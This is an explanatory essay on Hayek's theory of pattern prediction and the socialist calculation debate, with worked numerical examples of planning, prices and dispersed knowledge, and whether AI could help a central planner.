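# Hayek's pattern predictions and the theory of complex phenomena

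## Background: theories, data and the market order

The theory of complex phenomena is the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of what scientists can predict about systems with many connected parts, such as a market, a mind or an evolving species. Hayek (1899–1992) held that an observer of such a system can usually predict what kind of pattern will form, but not the particular events that will make it up. The theory grew out of the socialist calculation debate, in which economists argued from the 1920s onwards about whether a planner could work out what an economy should produce.

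In his Nobel lecture in economics, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek used a ball game to illustrate the limits of prediction. If the players are about equally skilled, who wins depends on facts such as how attentive each player is, what each of them perceives and how their hearts, lungs and muscles are working at every moment of play. Hayek thought that someone who had all these facts could probably predict the result. Nobody can collect them, so the result lies beyond scientific prediction, even though people who follow the game may know quite well what it depends on. A spectator who knows the rules of various games can still soon recognise which one she is watching, and then she knows what sort of moves to expect and what sort not to expect.

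Hayek's stipulation that the players are about equally skilled matters because, when one side is far stronger, spectators can often predict the winner without knowing the state of the players' lungs. How much an observer can predict therefore varies even within one sport.

### Hayek and the dispute over planning

Hayek taught at the London School of Economics and belonged to the Austrian school, a tradition in economics that explains prices and production by starting from individuals' choices. John Gray, in *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism*, describes the three decades after 1945 as a time when Hayek's work was neglected. Many governments were then following John Maynard Keynes's advice to support employment by keeping up total spending, and Hayek persistently criticized such policies. He received the Nobel prize at 75.

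Hayek's longest dispute was over central planning, in which one authority decides what an economy produces, how and for whom. He defended instead a market order, the arrangement of prices, output and trade that arises from many people's separate decisions without anyone designing it. Ludwig von Mises, an older member of the Austrian school, had opened the dispute in 1920 by arguing that planners could not compare the costs of different production methods without market prices for machines, land and materials.

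Hayek pointed out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that both sides of the debate over economic planning wanted planning of some kind, because anyone who decides how to use scarce resources is planning, even a baker ordering flour for next month. They disagreed over whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should each plan for themselves and compete with one another. Hayek proposed to judge the two systems by how fully each would use dispersed knowledge, which is knowledge of particular circumstances spread among many people, none of whom has all of it.

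### How prices guide decisions

Hayek used the example of tin to explain how the price system can get the right amounts of goods to the people who need them, even though nobody is in charge of the market order.

Suppose that a tin mine closes, or that a manufacturer discovers a new use for the metal. In either case less tin remains for everyone else, and buyers who compete for it push up the price. A canning firm that does not know the cause still responds to the higher price by using less tin or switching some of its products to another material. That switch raises demand for the substitute, so its price rises too, and the firms that use it begin to economise. The adjustment spreads to the substitutes of the substitutes, and to everything made of tin.

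Hardly any of these people need to know why tin became scarce. Hayek thought it significant that the cause does not affect what they should do. A firm needs to know only how much harder tin has become to get compared with the other things it might use, and it can read this from the price. He likened producers to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials and adjusts the machinery accordingly.

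A price in this sense reflects how much people's other uses for tin matter at that moment, and is not a property of the metal like its weight or melting point. Hayek argued that even a single planner who knew everything about a small economy would need numbers of the same sort. With a numerical value for each resource, the planner could compare the values and adjust one quantity after another, instead of reworking every relation between resources and goals each time anything changed.

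Hayek conceded that the price system works less well as prices become more rigid. In his tin example, he claimed only that tens of thousands of people would move in the right direction without anyone giving an order, not that markets adjust perfectly.

### Theories and data

An economist can understand how the tin market works and still be unable to say what tin will cost next month, because predicting the price takes data as well as a theory. A theory states how things of a certain kind depend on one another. Newton's theory of gravitation, for example, relates the motions of bodies to their masses and distances, but an astronomer who wants to predict the next eclipse must also know where the sun, the earth and the moon are now and how they are moving. Data, in Hayek's sense, are the particular facts like these that someone must put into a theory to get a particular prediction. A particular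 prediction states which specific event or value will occur, such as the date of the eclipse or next month's price of tin. Scott Scheall, in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, quotes a 1961 lecture in which Hayek said that predicting an event takes both a theory of what the event depends on and information about those circumstances.

An invented market for bread shows how much depends on the second requirement. Suppose the people of a town would take 120 loaves a day if bread were free, and two fewer for every penny on the price. The bakers supply four loaves a day for every penny on the price. Supply and demand are equal at 20 pence, when both are 80 loaves a day. If the townspeople grow hungrier and would take 150 free loaves a day, the price settles at 25 pence and the bakers sell 100.

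An economist may know the form of this theory without the numbers. She knows that people buy less bread as its price rises, that bakers bake more, and that the price settles where the two amounts are equal. She cannot calculate the price, but she can predict that if people come to want more bread at every price, both the price and the number of loaves sold will rise.

The nineteenth-century French economist Léon Walras extended this kind of reasoning from one good to all goods at once. Nobody can work out the price of bread in isolation, because the amount people buy also depends on the price of potatoes, on rents and on what the buyers earn, and those depend on other markets in turn. Walras therefore described the economy with a set of equations. For each good, one equation relates the quantity people want to all the prices, another relates the quantity producers offer to all the prices,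 and a third sets the two quantities equal. The unknowns are the prices and the quantities. Most of the equations contain many of the unknowns, so they have to be solved together, as simultaneous equations. The equations also depend on data about people's tastes, the resources they own and the techniques producers can use. Anyone who had all these data could calculate the price and quantity of every good.

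The founders of general equilibrium theory did not expect anyone to collect all the data its equations require. In his Nobel lecture, Hayek cited Vilfredo Pareto, who developed Walras's approach and thought it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could ascertain all the data. Hayek found the same idea in the Spanish schoolmen, sixteenth-century theologians who wrote of a mathematical price that depended on so many circumstances that only God could know it. He still valued the equations because they describe how prices and quantities are related even when the numbers are missing. In 1974 he saw the obstacle as collecting the facts rather than doing the arithmetic. Given the facts, he said, a modern computer should be able to derive the prediction easily enough.

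The word "data" means things given, and in *Economics and Knowledge* (1937) Hayek asked to whom they are given. Economists sometimes meant the facts as they really are and sometimes the facts as each person in the economy believes them to be. The two can differ, and people act on what they believe. In Hayek's example of house building, brickmakers, plumbers and future buyers prepare separately, each with a certain number of houses in mind. If they all prepare for the same number, they may all be able to carry out their plans, and Hayek called this compatibility of plans equilibrium. If the brickmakers prepare for 100 houses and the buyers have saved for 60, some of them will have to change their plans, however carefully each of them reasoned. So an economist who wanted to fill in the equations for a real market would need to know what people expect of one another, as well as physical facts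 such as the number of bricks.

### What a scientific statement must rule out

Hayek defended forecasts without numbers against the charge that they are too vague to count as science by drawing on Karl Popper, a philosopher of science who also came from Vienna. Popper held that a scientific statement must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could show it to be false. "Tomorrow it will either rain or not rain" fails this test because it agrees with every kind of weather. "Tomorrow it will rain" rules out a dry day, and "tomorrow it will rain between noon and one o'clock" rules out much more. The more possible outcomes a statement rules out, the more empirical content it has.

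Popper preferred theories with more content because their mistakes are easier to detect. Moldoveanu, in *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, illustrates this with two theories of a planet's orbit, one that it is a circle and one that it is an ellipse. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so the circle theory rules out more paths, and astronomers need fewer observations to refute it.

The spectator at the ball game makes a falsifiable forecast in this sense. Once she has decided that the game is association football, she expects that the outfield players will not run about with the ball in their hands. If they do so repeatedly and the referee does not object, she was wrong. Her forecast rules out far less than a forecast that the home side will win by two goals to one, but Hayek's minimum was very low. He wrote in a 1955 essay that a statement which excludes only one conceivable event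 is still a prediction and may prove false (reprinted in DBx 2017, *Quotation of the Day*, on the blog Cafe Hayek). Such a statement therefore counts as scientific, though it may or may not be useful.

Popper's influence on Hayek goes back at least to Hayek's 1937 essay. Hayek wrote there that the part of economics concerned with causes and effects must be capable of verification, and added in a footnote, "Or rather falsification." Scholars disagree about how much of a change this was. Mises had treated economics as a body of conclusions deduced with certainty from axioms about human action, and the historian of economics T. W. Hutchison divided Hayek's work into an earlier period close to Mises and a later one close to Popper. Gray, in Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science*, finds no evidence that Hayek ever accepted Mises's view. According to Gray, Hayek took from Popper the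 idea that falsifiability is the mark of science and the conviction that the natural and social sciences share one method.

### The main texts

Hayek developed the theory over some forty years, mostly in essays.

- 1920: Mises, in "Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth", argued that planners cannot compare costs without market prices.
- 1935: Hayek edited *Collectivist Economic Planning*, which brought the argument to English readers, and added his own assessment of the replies to it.
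- 1937: In "Economics and Knowledge" he asked how people come to know the facts on which they act.
- 1940: In "Socialist Calculation: The Competitive 'Solution'" he answered Oskar Lange and other socialists, who had proposed that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error.
- 1945: In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" he presented prices as a way of using knowledge that nobody holds in full.
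- 1952: *The Counter-Revolution of Science* reprinted his wartime essays against copying the methods of physics in the study of society. In Bruce Caldwell's summary, which Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) reproduces, one can describe how a footpath will form but usually not predict its exact position. *The Sensory Order*, from the same year, set out Hayek's theory of the mind.
- 1955: In *Degrees of Explanation* he argued that explanations and predictions can be more or less specific, and that the procedures of physics may not suit every science.
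- 1964: "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" gave the fullest statement of what a pattern prediction is. Hayek had finished it in December 1961, as he recalls in a note that the German edition, Hayek's *Die Theorie komplexer Phänomene* (1972), reprints.
- 1974: In "The Pretence of Knowledge" he applied the theory to the inflation and unemployment of the day, and warned economists against claiming more exact knowledge than they had.

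A spectator loses nothing by not knowing who will win, but a minister may have to approve an economic plan before anyone can tell what will happen in detail. A person who must approve a plan drawn up by an AI system may face the same problem, though Hayek never discussed that case. Both cases raise the questions of what people can know in advance about a complex order when they will never have all the data, and whether that knowledge is enough to approve a plan.

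## Economic calculation: could a planner work out what to produce?

The dispute over planning began with a narrower problem than predicting prices. Even planners who know what people want must choose among many ways of making it. Mises's essay *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) is about this choice.

One of his targets was Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist who had studied how governments directed production during the First World War. Neurath thought that a socialist state could plan without money, using physical units such as tons of coal, metres of cloth and hours of work. He believed that no single unit could express everything that affects people's well-being.

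### Mises's argument

Mises started from the definition of socialism, under which the community owns all the means of production. Nobody then buys or sells a mine, a machine or a stock of half-finished steel, so no prices can form for these goods. Without prices, planners have no common unit in which to add up the steel, coal and labour that a project would use, so they cannot tell which of two ways of doing a job costs less.

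His example was building a railway, and some invented figures show the difficulty. A tunnel through a hill would take 900 tons of steel and 40,000 hours of labour. A longer line around the hill would take 1,400 tons of steel and 25,000 hours. Neither route uses less of both, so the physical quantities alone don't show which is better. If labour costs 50 pence an hour and steel £10 a ton, the tunnel costs £29,000 and the longer line £26,500. If steel costs £20 a ton, the tunnel costs £38,000 and the longer line £40,500. The right choice depends on how badly everyone else needs steel, and Neurath's planners would have no figure for that.

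Mises conceded a good deal to socialists. People under socialism could swap consumer goods, and if they exchanged one cigar for five cigarettes, planners would learn how the two compare. Planners could also decide that they preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil. A farmer living alone can choose between pasture and hunting without accounts, because he can follow each process from start to finish. Even a state railway can keep sensible accounts as long as private firms around it still trade steel. And if the same events recurred forever, planners could in theory keep using methods inherited from the market. But Mises thought that no real economy repeats itself this way, and that the change to socialism would itself disrupt the old pattern of production.

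Mises also considered two ways of rescuing calculation. The first was for state enterprises to charge one another for supplies, so that a coal syndicate sold coal to an iron syndicate. He replied that a genuine price would form only if each syndicate owned its mines or furnaces, and he did not count that as socialism. The second was to value goods by the hours of labour needed to make them. He imagined two goods that each take ten hours to make, including one hour to extract each unit of raw material. One good uses two units of the material and the other uses one. A planner who counts only hours would value them equally, even if the material is scarce. Labour also differs in quality, and Mises thought only a market could show how many hours of simple work an hour of skilled work is worth.

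Later socialists mostly accepted that planners need a number for how scarce each resource is, but they disputed that only trade between owners could supply it.

### Equations and experiments

In 1908, the Italian economist Enrico Barone had already described another source for the numbers. He imagined a ministry of production trying to make the best use of a country's resources, and showed that it would have to solve the same sort of simultaneous equations that Walras had written for a competitive market. The solution would include a value for each resource, and these values would serve as prices. Jacek Kochanowicz notes in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay that Barone did not believe a ministry could do this in practice.

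Fred Taylor, an American economist, proposed in 1928 that planners find the values by experiment. They would draw up a table with a provisional value for every resource and tell managers to treat it as correct. If planners had valued a material too low, managers would use it freely and stocks would run out early, while too high a value would leave some unused. Planners would then correct the table and try again. H. D. Dickinson, a British economist, suggested in 1933 that a socialist state could estimate demand and costs from statistics and solve the equations directly.

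Hayek answered these proposals in *Collectivist Economic Planning* in 1935. He granted that solving the equations was logically possible. His first objection was that planners would need a description of every machine, building and stock of materials, including its condition and location, as well as every technique that anyone might use. By his estimate, they would then have to solve hundreds of thousands of equations, and solve them again whenever the facts changed. He thought nobody could do this in a lifetime with the methods of 1935.

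### Lange's trial and error

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, set out the best-known reply in 1936 and 1937. He credited Mises with making socialists take the problem of cost seriously, and proposed, half in jest, that they put up a statue of him in the hall of their planning board. Lange then distinguished two meanings of "price": the rate at which people exchange two goods in a market and, more generally, the terms on which someone can have one thing instead of another. He argued that planners need prices only in the general sense, and that a board could set them.

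In his scheme, people buy consumer goods and choose their jobs freely, while the board sets accounting prices for the means of production. Managers of state enterprises take these prices as fixed. They must use the cheapest combination of inputs and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as its price. Those who run a whole industry make the same comparison when deciding whether to build or close plants. The board raises the price of any input in shortage and lowers the price of any in surplus.

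Suppose that at a price of *p* pounds a ton, managers ask for 100 − 2*p* tons of coal and the mines produce 10 + *p*. The mines produce more at a higher price because coal that was too expensive to dig now covers its cost. At £20 a ton, managers ask for 60 tons and the mines produce 30, which leaves a shortage of 30 tons. The board changes the price by *k* times the excess demand, where *k* is a number it has chosen:

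new price = *p* + *k* × [(100 − 2*p*) − (10 + *p*)] = *p* + *k* × (90 − 3*p*)

With *k* = 0.2, the board responds to the shortage of 30 tons by raising the price by £6, to £26. The shortage is now 12 tons, so the board raises the price to £28.40, and in the next round to £29.36. The price approaches £30, at which managers ask for 40 tons and the mines produce 40. The board only has to observe the shortage in each round and does not need to know either formula.

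With *k* = 0.7 the board overshoots. It raises the price from £20 to £41, finds 33 tons of unwanted coal, cuts the price to £17.90 and then raises it to £43.31. Each round multiplies the price's distance from £30 by 1 − 3*k*, because the shortage shrinks by three tons for every pound added to the price. That factor is 0.4 when *k* is 0.2, so the price gets closer to £30 each round. It is −1.1 when *k* is 0.7, so each new price is on the other side of £30 and 10% further from it. The procedure works here only if *k* is below two thirds. A board that doesn't know how strongly people respond to prices can reduce the risk of overshooting by choosing a small *k*, but it will then take longer to correct a mistake.

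A real board would have to adjust thousands of prices at once, and a change in the price of coal would affect the demand for oil and steel. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) point out in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* that Lange knew such a system might have several equilibria or never settle at one, but assumed that a single stable equilibrium was normal. Any market whose prices followed the same rule would face the same risk, so instability is not unique to socialism.

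Cottrell, an economist, and Cockshott, a computer scientist, defend planning but see a more serious fault in Lange's version. In the first round of the example, factories ask for 60 tons of coal but receive only 30. In a market, the coal would go to whoever paid most while the price was still changing. Lange's managers must treat the official price as fixed, so somebody has to ration the coal, and factories that go short may fail to supply others. Cottrell and Cockshott conclude that planners would need a consistent plan before the trial and error finished.

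### Hayek's reply of 1940

Hayek's argument in his 1940 article on Lange relied largely on the point that equilibrium prices keep changing in a real economy. He wrote that how close a planning board could come to them "depends entirely on the speed with which the adjustments can be made."

Suppose demand in the coal example keeps growing, so that the price at which supply equals demand rises by £3 between adjustments. With *k* = 0.2 the board closes three fifths of the gap between the official price and this price each time, but just before each adjustment the official price still ends up about £5 too low, which leaves a shortage of 15 tons. If the board adjusts half as often while demand grows at the same pace, the gap settles at £10 and the shortage at 30 tons. Private sellers can also be slow to change their prices, so the comparison with a market depends on how much slower a board would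 be.

Hayek also objected that a board would have to set uniform prices for broad classes of goods. A ton of coal in a freezing city in January is worth more than a ton at the mine in June, and buyers and sellers can agree on a different price for each. Much industrial equipment has no standard price, because manufacturers build it to order.

Hayek also objected to Lange's rule that managers must use the cheapest method. He pointed out that nobody knows the cheapest method until someone has found it, and that it may change from day to day. In a competitive market, a newcomer who believes he can make something for less can risk his own money and undercut the existing firms. Lange's managers cannot test a new idea this way because they take the official price as given. Knowledge of these costs is part of the dispersed knowledge discussed in the next section.

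Hayek also worried about the managers' incentives. To check that a manager had chosen the cheapest method, an inspector would have to repeat the manager's calculations and work out what other methods would have cost. Kochanowicz sums up the objection in his introduction to Mises's essay by saying that the scheme would require an army of controllers. If a risky investment failed, the inspector would also have to decide whether the manager had been careless or unlucky.

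Cottrell and Cockshott think a socialist economy could find substitutes for the entrepreneur. It could set aside part of its labour for experiments, let people with new ideas apply to more than one funding agency, and promote experts whose judgement proved good. They accept that planners must then be able to close enterprises that waste resources. David Granick, whose work they cite, found that Soviet workers' practical right to keep their particular jobs had held back the country's development. Cottrell and Cockshott's proposal answers the claim that only people hoping to become rich will innovate, but it does not show how well a funding agency would choose among untried ideas.

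### Did Lange win?

For several decades after the war, many economists thought that he had. Cottrell and Cockshott trace this view to Abram Bergson, Joseph Schumpeter and Paul Samuelson. According to Bergson, Barone had answered Mises's argument before Mises made it. Bergson also held that Hayek then retreated to the weaker claim that planners could not solve so many equations in practice, and that Lange showed they could use trial and error instead.

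The American economist Don Lavoie challenged this history in *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985), arguing that the two sides had been discussing different problems. Lange wanted to find the right prices when tastes and techniques were already settled, while Mises and Hayek wanted to know how an economy discovers and adapts to new ones. Mises and Hayek had never denied that planning could work if nothing changed. Lavoie also criticised Hayek for mentioning, in 1935, the number of equations a planner would have to solve, because this suggested that faster computers could make planning work.

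Cottrell and Cockshott reply that Lange did say how prices would adjust after a change, whereas Mises had conceded only the case in which nothing ever changes. The coal example supports their point, since the board's price follows demand as it grows. But it also has the gap Lavoie identified, because the formulas for supply and demand are given from the start and nobody finds a cheaper way to dig coal.

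### Could a computer do the work?

Lange returned to the argument in his 1967 essay "The Computer and the Market". He now thought that planners could put the equations into an electronic computer and have the answer in less than a second. He wrote that the market could be seen as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age."

Running the trial and error inside a computer would prevent the shortages that arise while prices are still wrong, because planners would find the right price before anyone dug any coal. But it would lose the main attraction of Lange's 1936 scheme, in which the board learned about demand from the orders managers placed and did not need the formula 100 − 2*p*. A computer can work out the price of £30 only if somebody enters that formula first, and Cottrell and Cockshott agree with Mises that planners could not have a complete description of consumer demand in advance.

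They proposed using computers instead to calculate how much labour goes into each product, including the labour that went into its materials. Suppose a ton of coal takes two hours of direct labour and a tenth of a ton of steel, and a ton of steel takes seven hours and a ton of coal. The total labour in each then depends on the total in the other. A computer can start with the direct labour alone, 2 and 7 hours, and use those figures to estimate the labour in the materials. Adding that estimate to the direct labour gives 2.7 and 9 hours. Repeating the calculation gives 2.9 and 9.7, and the totals soon approach 3 hours for coal and 10 for steel. The same method can calculate the total coal and steel the economy must produce to deliver a chosen list of final goods.

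Cottrell and Cockshott estimated that a mid-1980s supercomputer would need about 1.5 million years to solve such equations by the standard method for an economy with ten million products. Repeated approximation would take about three years. But most products directly use only a few inputs, perhaps a hundred of the ten million, and a program that skips the unused ones could finish in about 17 minutes. The first Soviet table of product inputs, from 1960, covered only 157 products. Cottrell and Cockshott thought that cheap computers in every enterprise could collect the figures for a complete table.

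In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) objected to an earlier version of this calculation by Cockshott on the grounds that the computer adds up the resources required by a plan somebody has already chosen. Planners must first decide how much of each good they want and which method to use for it. To choose between a method that takes more steel and one that takes more labour, as with the two railway routes, they have to know what steel is worth. Cottrell and Cockshott would have them compare total labour, but then Mises's objection about scarce materials applies again. They propose charging industries that use up such materials for research into substitutes, and admit that no simple formula gives the amount of research to do.

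The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had developed linear programming, a method for choosing among techniques, in the 1930s. Planners give each final good a weight and look for the plan with the largest weighted total that stays within the available resources. The calculation also produces a shadow price for each resource, which measures how much the total would rise with one more unit of it. With a shadow price for steel, planners could choose between the tunnel and the longer line. Contrary to Mises, the method shows that prices for capital goods can be found without trade between owners, provided that planners have the data and know what they want to maximize.

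Shalizi estimated how long the calculation would take for a whole economy in a companion essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). For a problem with *n* quantities to choose, *m* constraints and a permitted error of *ε*, the best guaranteed number of steps grows in proportion to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*)

If the constraints increase in step with the quantities, the work grows as *n* to the power 3.5. Shalizi started from an estimate that the Soviet economy had 12 million distinct products, and generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so planners must treat the same product in different places as different goods. With a thousand places there are 12 billion quantities and about 30 billion times as much work, so one plan would take roughly a thousand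 years. Tolerating an error of one in a thousand instead of one in a million would only halve the work. No one knows a quicker way to calculate the prices alone.

Shalizi's estimate doesn't settle the question. It assumes the computer speeds of 2012 and the worst case for a problem of a given size, and real economies may be easier to plan. Programs for such problems have also improved quickly. The optimization expert Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Shalizi described the limit as one of scale, and thought that planning already works within a limited field when the planners have good data and a clear goal. A planner might also do as well as a market without finding the best possible plan, because real markets don't produce the best possible outcome either.

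Fixed costs are another problem for linear programming, which assumes that twice the output takes twice the inputs. An aircraft from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway even if it carries one passenger. Shalizi notes that no general method can find the best plan efficiently when such costs are common. Fixed costs also undermine the standard proofs that markets make the best use of resources.

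Faster computers cannot determine how to weight the final goods against one another. Someone must decide how many towels are worth giving up for a nappy, and people disagree about such trade-offs. Shalizi considered letting citizens vote on short summaries of rival plans, but he was troubled that the planning office would then fill in the details, which involves value judgements just as much as choosing the summary does.

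### A planner that beat simulated markets

A recent computer experiment appears to favour planning. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) compared a planner with two markets in simulated economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner used an imperfect estimate of demand to calculate how much each sector had to produce, much as Cottrell and Cockshott proposed. In the ordinary market, firms responded to prices that rose when goods were short. In the second market, stronger hedging and arbitrage (trading on price differences) steadied supply and prices. The program scored each system on eleven kinds of failure, including unmet needs, inequality, poor quality and corruption. Lower scores were better.

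The planner had the lowest loss in every economy. Its average loss was 0.10 in the ten main economies, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the improved one. In five further economies that Fernández Salguero had held back for a second test, the planner's average loss was 0.11, and the markets' were again 0.31 and 0.27.

Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as evidence that planning works better. The planner used the table showing which inputs each sector needs, while the market firms did not use it or have to buy inputs. In one typical economy, 40.7% of sectors had no firm, and firms could not move into empty sectors. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so it could not lose points for them. Four of the five types of economy in the second test had already appeared in the first. A rule that directed the planner's supplies towards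 essential goods closely matched one of the measures in the score.

The simulated markets also left out much of what Hayek defended against Lange. A single formula raised the price of any good in short supply, as Lange's board would have done, and no firm could invent a product or discover a new method of production. The planner started with the full table of techniques and estimated demand to within about 3% on average, so the experiment could not show whether a real planner could collect such facts.

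## Dispersed knowledge: what a planner cannot collect, and whether AI changes that

Hayek came to think that the main obstacle to central planning was collecting the facts rather than solving the equations, an argument he developed in two essays, from 1937 and 1945. Faster computers alone do not remove this obstacle, but AI might, because it can gather and interpret kinds of information that no statistical office of the 1940s could have handled.

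### From equations to knowledge

In 1937 Hayek complained that economists explained equilibrium by assuming what they needed to explain. They imagined a perfect market in which everyone learns of every event at once, and then showed that people's plans would fit together, which Hayek thought was true by definition. He wanted economists to explain how people who each know only a little come to act as if someone had coordinated them. He called this the problem of the division of knowledge, by analogy with the division of labour, and considered it the central problem of economics as a social science.

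He also asked how much each person has to know, and answered that a person's beliefs need to be right only on the points he will run into while carrying out his plan. A baker who never comes across a cheaper flour can carry on for years without changing anything. Everyone's plans may then be compatible even though people are missing opportunities. Hayek thought further conditions would have to hold for the outcome to match what an omniscient dictator could achieve. One was probably that, for every possible use of a resource, at least one of its owners knows about that use. He admitted that he knew of no real attempt to work these conditions out.

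The 1945 essay turned this into an argument against planning. Joseph Schumpeter had written that consumers, in valuing consumer goods, also value the means of producing them. Hayek replied that the value of an oven depends on how many ovens there are and what else they could bake, as well as on how much people want bread. Someone who knew all these facts could deduce the oven's value, but no one knows them all.

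### What users of tin learn from its price

A firm in Hayek's tin example has to learn very little to respond to a shortage. Suppose it could stop using tin in one of its products at a cost of £1,200 for every ton it saves. It keeps using tin while the price is £1,000 a ton and stops when the price rises to £1,300. It needs to learn only that other buyers will now pay £1,300 for a ton that is worth £1,200 to the firm, not who they are or why tin is short.

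A few people do have to know the cause. In Hayek's example, some traders hear of the new demand directly and send tin to meet it. Others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from elsewhere. He thought people's limited fields of vision overlap enough for the information to travel through many intermediaries.

Hayek's claim that the cause doesn't matter holds best for quick adjustments. If the firm can only switch by building a production line that takes five years to pay for itself, it will want to know whether the mine is likely to reopen next month. The firm may not be able to judge that from today's price alone, although a price for tin delivered in later years would help.

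Prices also leave out much of what people know, so dispersed knowledge can go to waste in a market economy too. The economist Lynne Kiesling defends Hayek in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, but points out that prices reflect only people's decisions to buy or sell, and so cannot reflect everything they know. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, gives an example from a software company. A developer knows that the system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, and a manager knows which users this could harm. Gogoll argues that companies have nothing like a price system to bring such pieces of ethical knowledge together.

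### Four obstacles to collecting knowledge

People who refer to Hayek's "knowledge problem" often treat four different claims as one. The claims are that knowledge is scattered among many people, that people cannot always put what they know into words, that knowledge goes out of date, and that some knowledge does not exist until competition gives people a reason to look for it. Better technology helps much more with some of these obstacles than with others.

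Hayek's examples of scattered knowledge included a machine that stands idle part of the time, spare stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, and half-empty tramp steamers, which are cargo ships with no fixed route. He argued that a central authority could not get such facts from statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location and quality. Sensors and cheap storage have removed much of this obstacle, since a database can list each ship's position and free space separately. Collecting plans in one place can also have an advantage over a market. In Hayek's house-building example, a planner who could see everyone's preparations could warn the brickmakers before they made too many bricks.

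People sometimes have reasons to withhold what they know. A factory manager who expects a higher target if she reports an idle machine may not report it. A sensor would show that the machine is idle, but not that she is keeping it free for an order she expects on Thursday. Hayek wrote that others can use this kind of knowledge only if they leave the decisions that depend on it to the person who has it, or make them with her active cooperation.

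Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but cannot state. Kiesling borrows Don Lavoie's example that most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain the physics that keeps it upright. Hayek made a similar point about work in his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He said that people could not recite many of their useful skills or report them to a government agency, because these skills consist largely in an ability to notice certain conditions.

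No questionnaire can collect such skills, but developers can train a model on recordings of people using them. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI is already extracting tacit knowledge in this way. They cite systems that learn from transcripts of skilled employees at work and from the driving records of autonomous cars. Better models can thus remove part of the obstacle, but they help less with skills that nobody has recorded or cases so rare that the records hardly contain them.

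Knowledge also goes out of date. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because of change, and that a factory keeps running because somebody steps in at once when a supplier fails to deliver. Sensors and networks can now report the failed delivery within seconds. As with Lange's official prices, whether this is fast enough depends on whether the centre can respond faster than the situation changes. Faster technology removes this obstacle for many ordinary goods, but it can also speed up the changes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention financial trading, where firms put their computers close to the exchange because even a very short delay costs them money.

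In 1968 Hayek described competition as a way of discovering facts that without it "would remain unknown or at least would not be used." He argued that people find out through competition which things are goods and how scarce they are, whereas economists usually take both as given. Suppose a baker suspects that night-shift workers would buy fresh bread at five in the morning. She doesn't know how many would come, and the workers have never had to think about it. If she opens early and sells out, other bakers will copy her, and if nobody comes, she loses her money. Until somebody tries it, there are no sales for a sensor or database to record.

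More sensors and storage therefore do not remove this obstacle. A better model might reduce it, by predicting the baker's sales from those of similar shops or by suggesting the early opening itself. A planning board could also open the shop as an experiment. But it could not easily reproduce a large number of people who are free to try ideas the board thinks are bad, and who bear the losses from their own mistakes.

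The value of this freedom is hard to judge. Hayek accepted that nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts, because the tester would have to know beforehand what there was to discover. He thought one could only compare societies that rely on competition with those that do not, and that historically the first had clearly done better. He also conceded that a market produces less than would be possible if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were in one computer. But he thought it unfair to judge markets by this standard, because no known method could reach it. By that reasoning, it would be fair to compare markets with an AI planner that came close to the standard.

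### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a small mathematical model of a firm to study the effect of AI. The model has three parties, for example the headquarters of a café chain and the managers of two cafés. They first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they earn an income together and divide it.

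Ownership matters because of how the two managers and headquarters divide the income. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds when it joins the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join. The two managers cannot work together without headquarters. In three of the six possible orders, a given manager joins before headquarters does, so she adds only what she can earn alone. In one she joins when only headquarters is there, and in the other two she joins last. Her reward for a little more effort is therefore one half of what the effort would add if she worked alone, plus one sixth of what it would add with headquarters only, plus one third of what it would add with all three working together.

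Everyone bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of what it earns, so everyone does too little. The better form of ownership is the one that gives the parties stronger reasons to make an effort.

Two numbers affect the comparison. The coordination multiplier, *λ*, is how many times more valuable a party's extra effort becomes when the group it works in controls both cafés instead of one. Local autonomy, *α*, ranges from 0 to 1 and is the fraction of the value of a manager's effort that she could still obtain with her own café but without headquarters.

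Let *v* be what a little more effort adds when a manager and headquarters have only her café to work with. The part of her reward that comes from all three working together is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it can be left out. The rest is

- *λv*/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, because headquarters brings the second café with it and the manager has nothing to run alone;
- *v*/6 + *αv*/2 if each manager owns her café.

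The manager has more reason to make an effort under headquarters' ownership if the first amount is larger than the second, which means that

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Headquarters' incentives are always stronger when it owns both cafés. If the inequality also holds, all three parties do more under central ownership and the surplus is larger, which is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's first proposition.

Suppose *v* is £12 and *α* is 0.5. A manager who owns her café gets £2 + £3 = £5 for the extra effort. When headquarters owns the café, she gets £4 if coordination doubles the value of effort and £6 if it triples it. At a multiplier of 2.5, she gets £5 under either form of ownership. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can still be better below that multiplier if headquarters' extra effort is worth more than the effort the managers no longer make.

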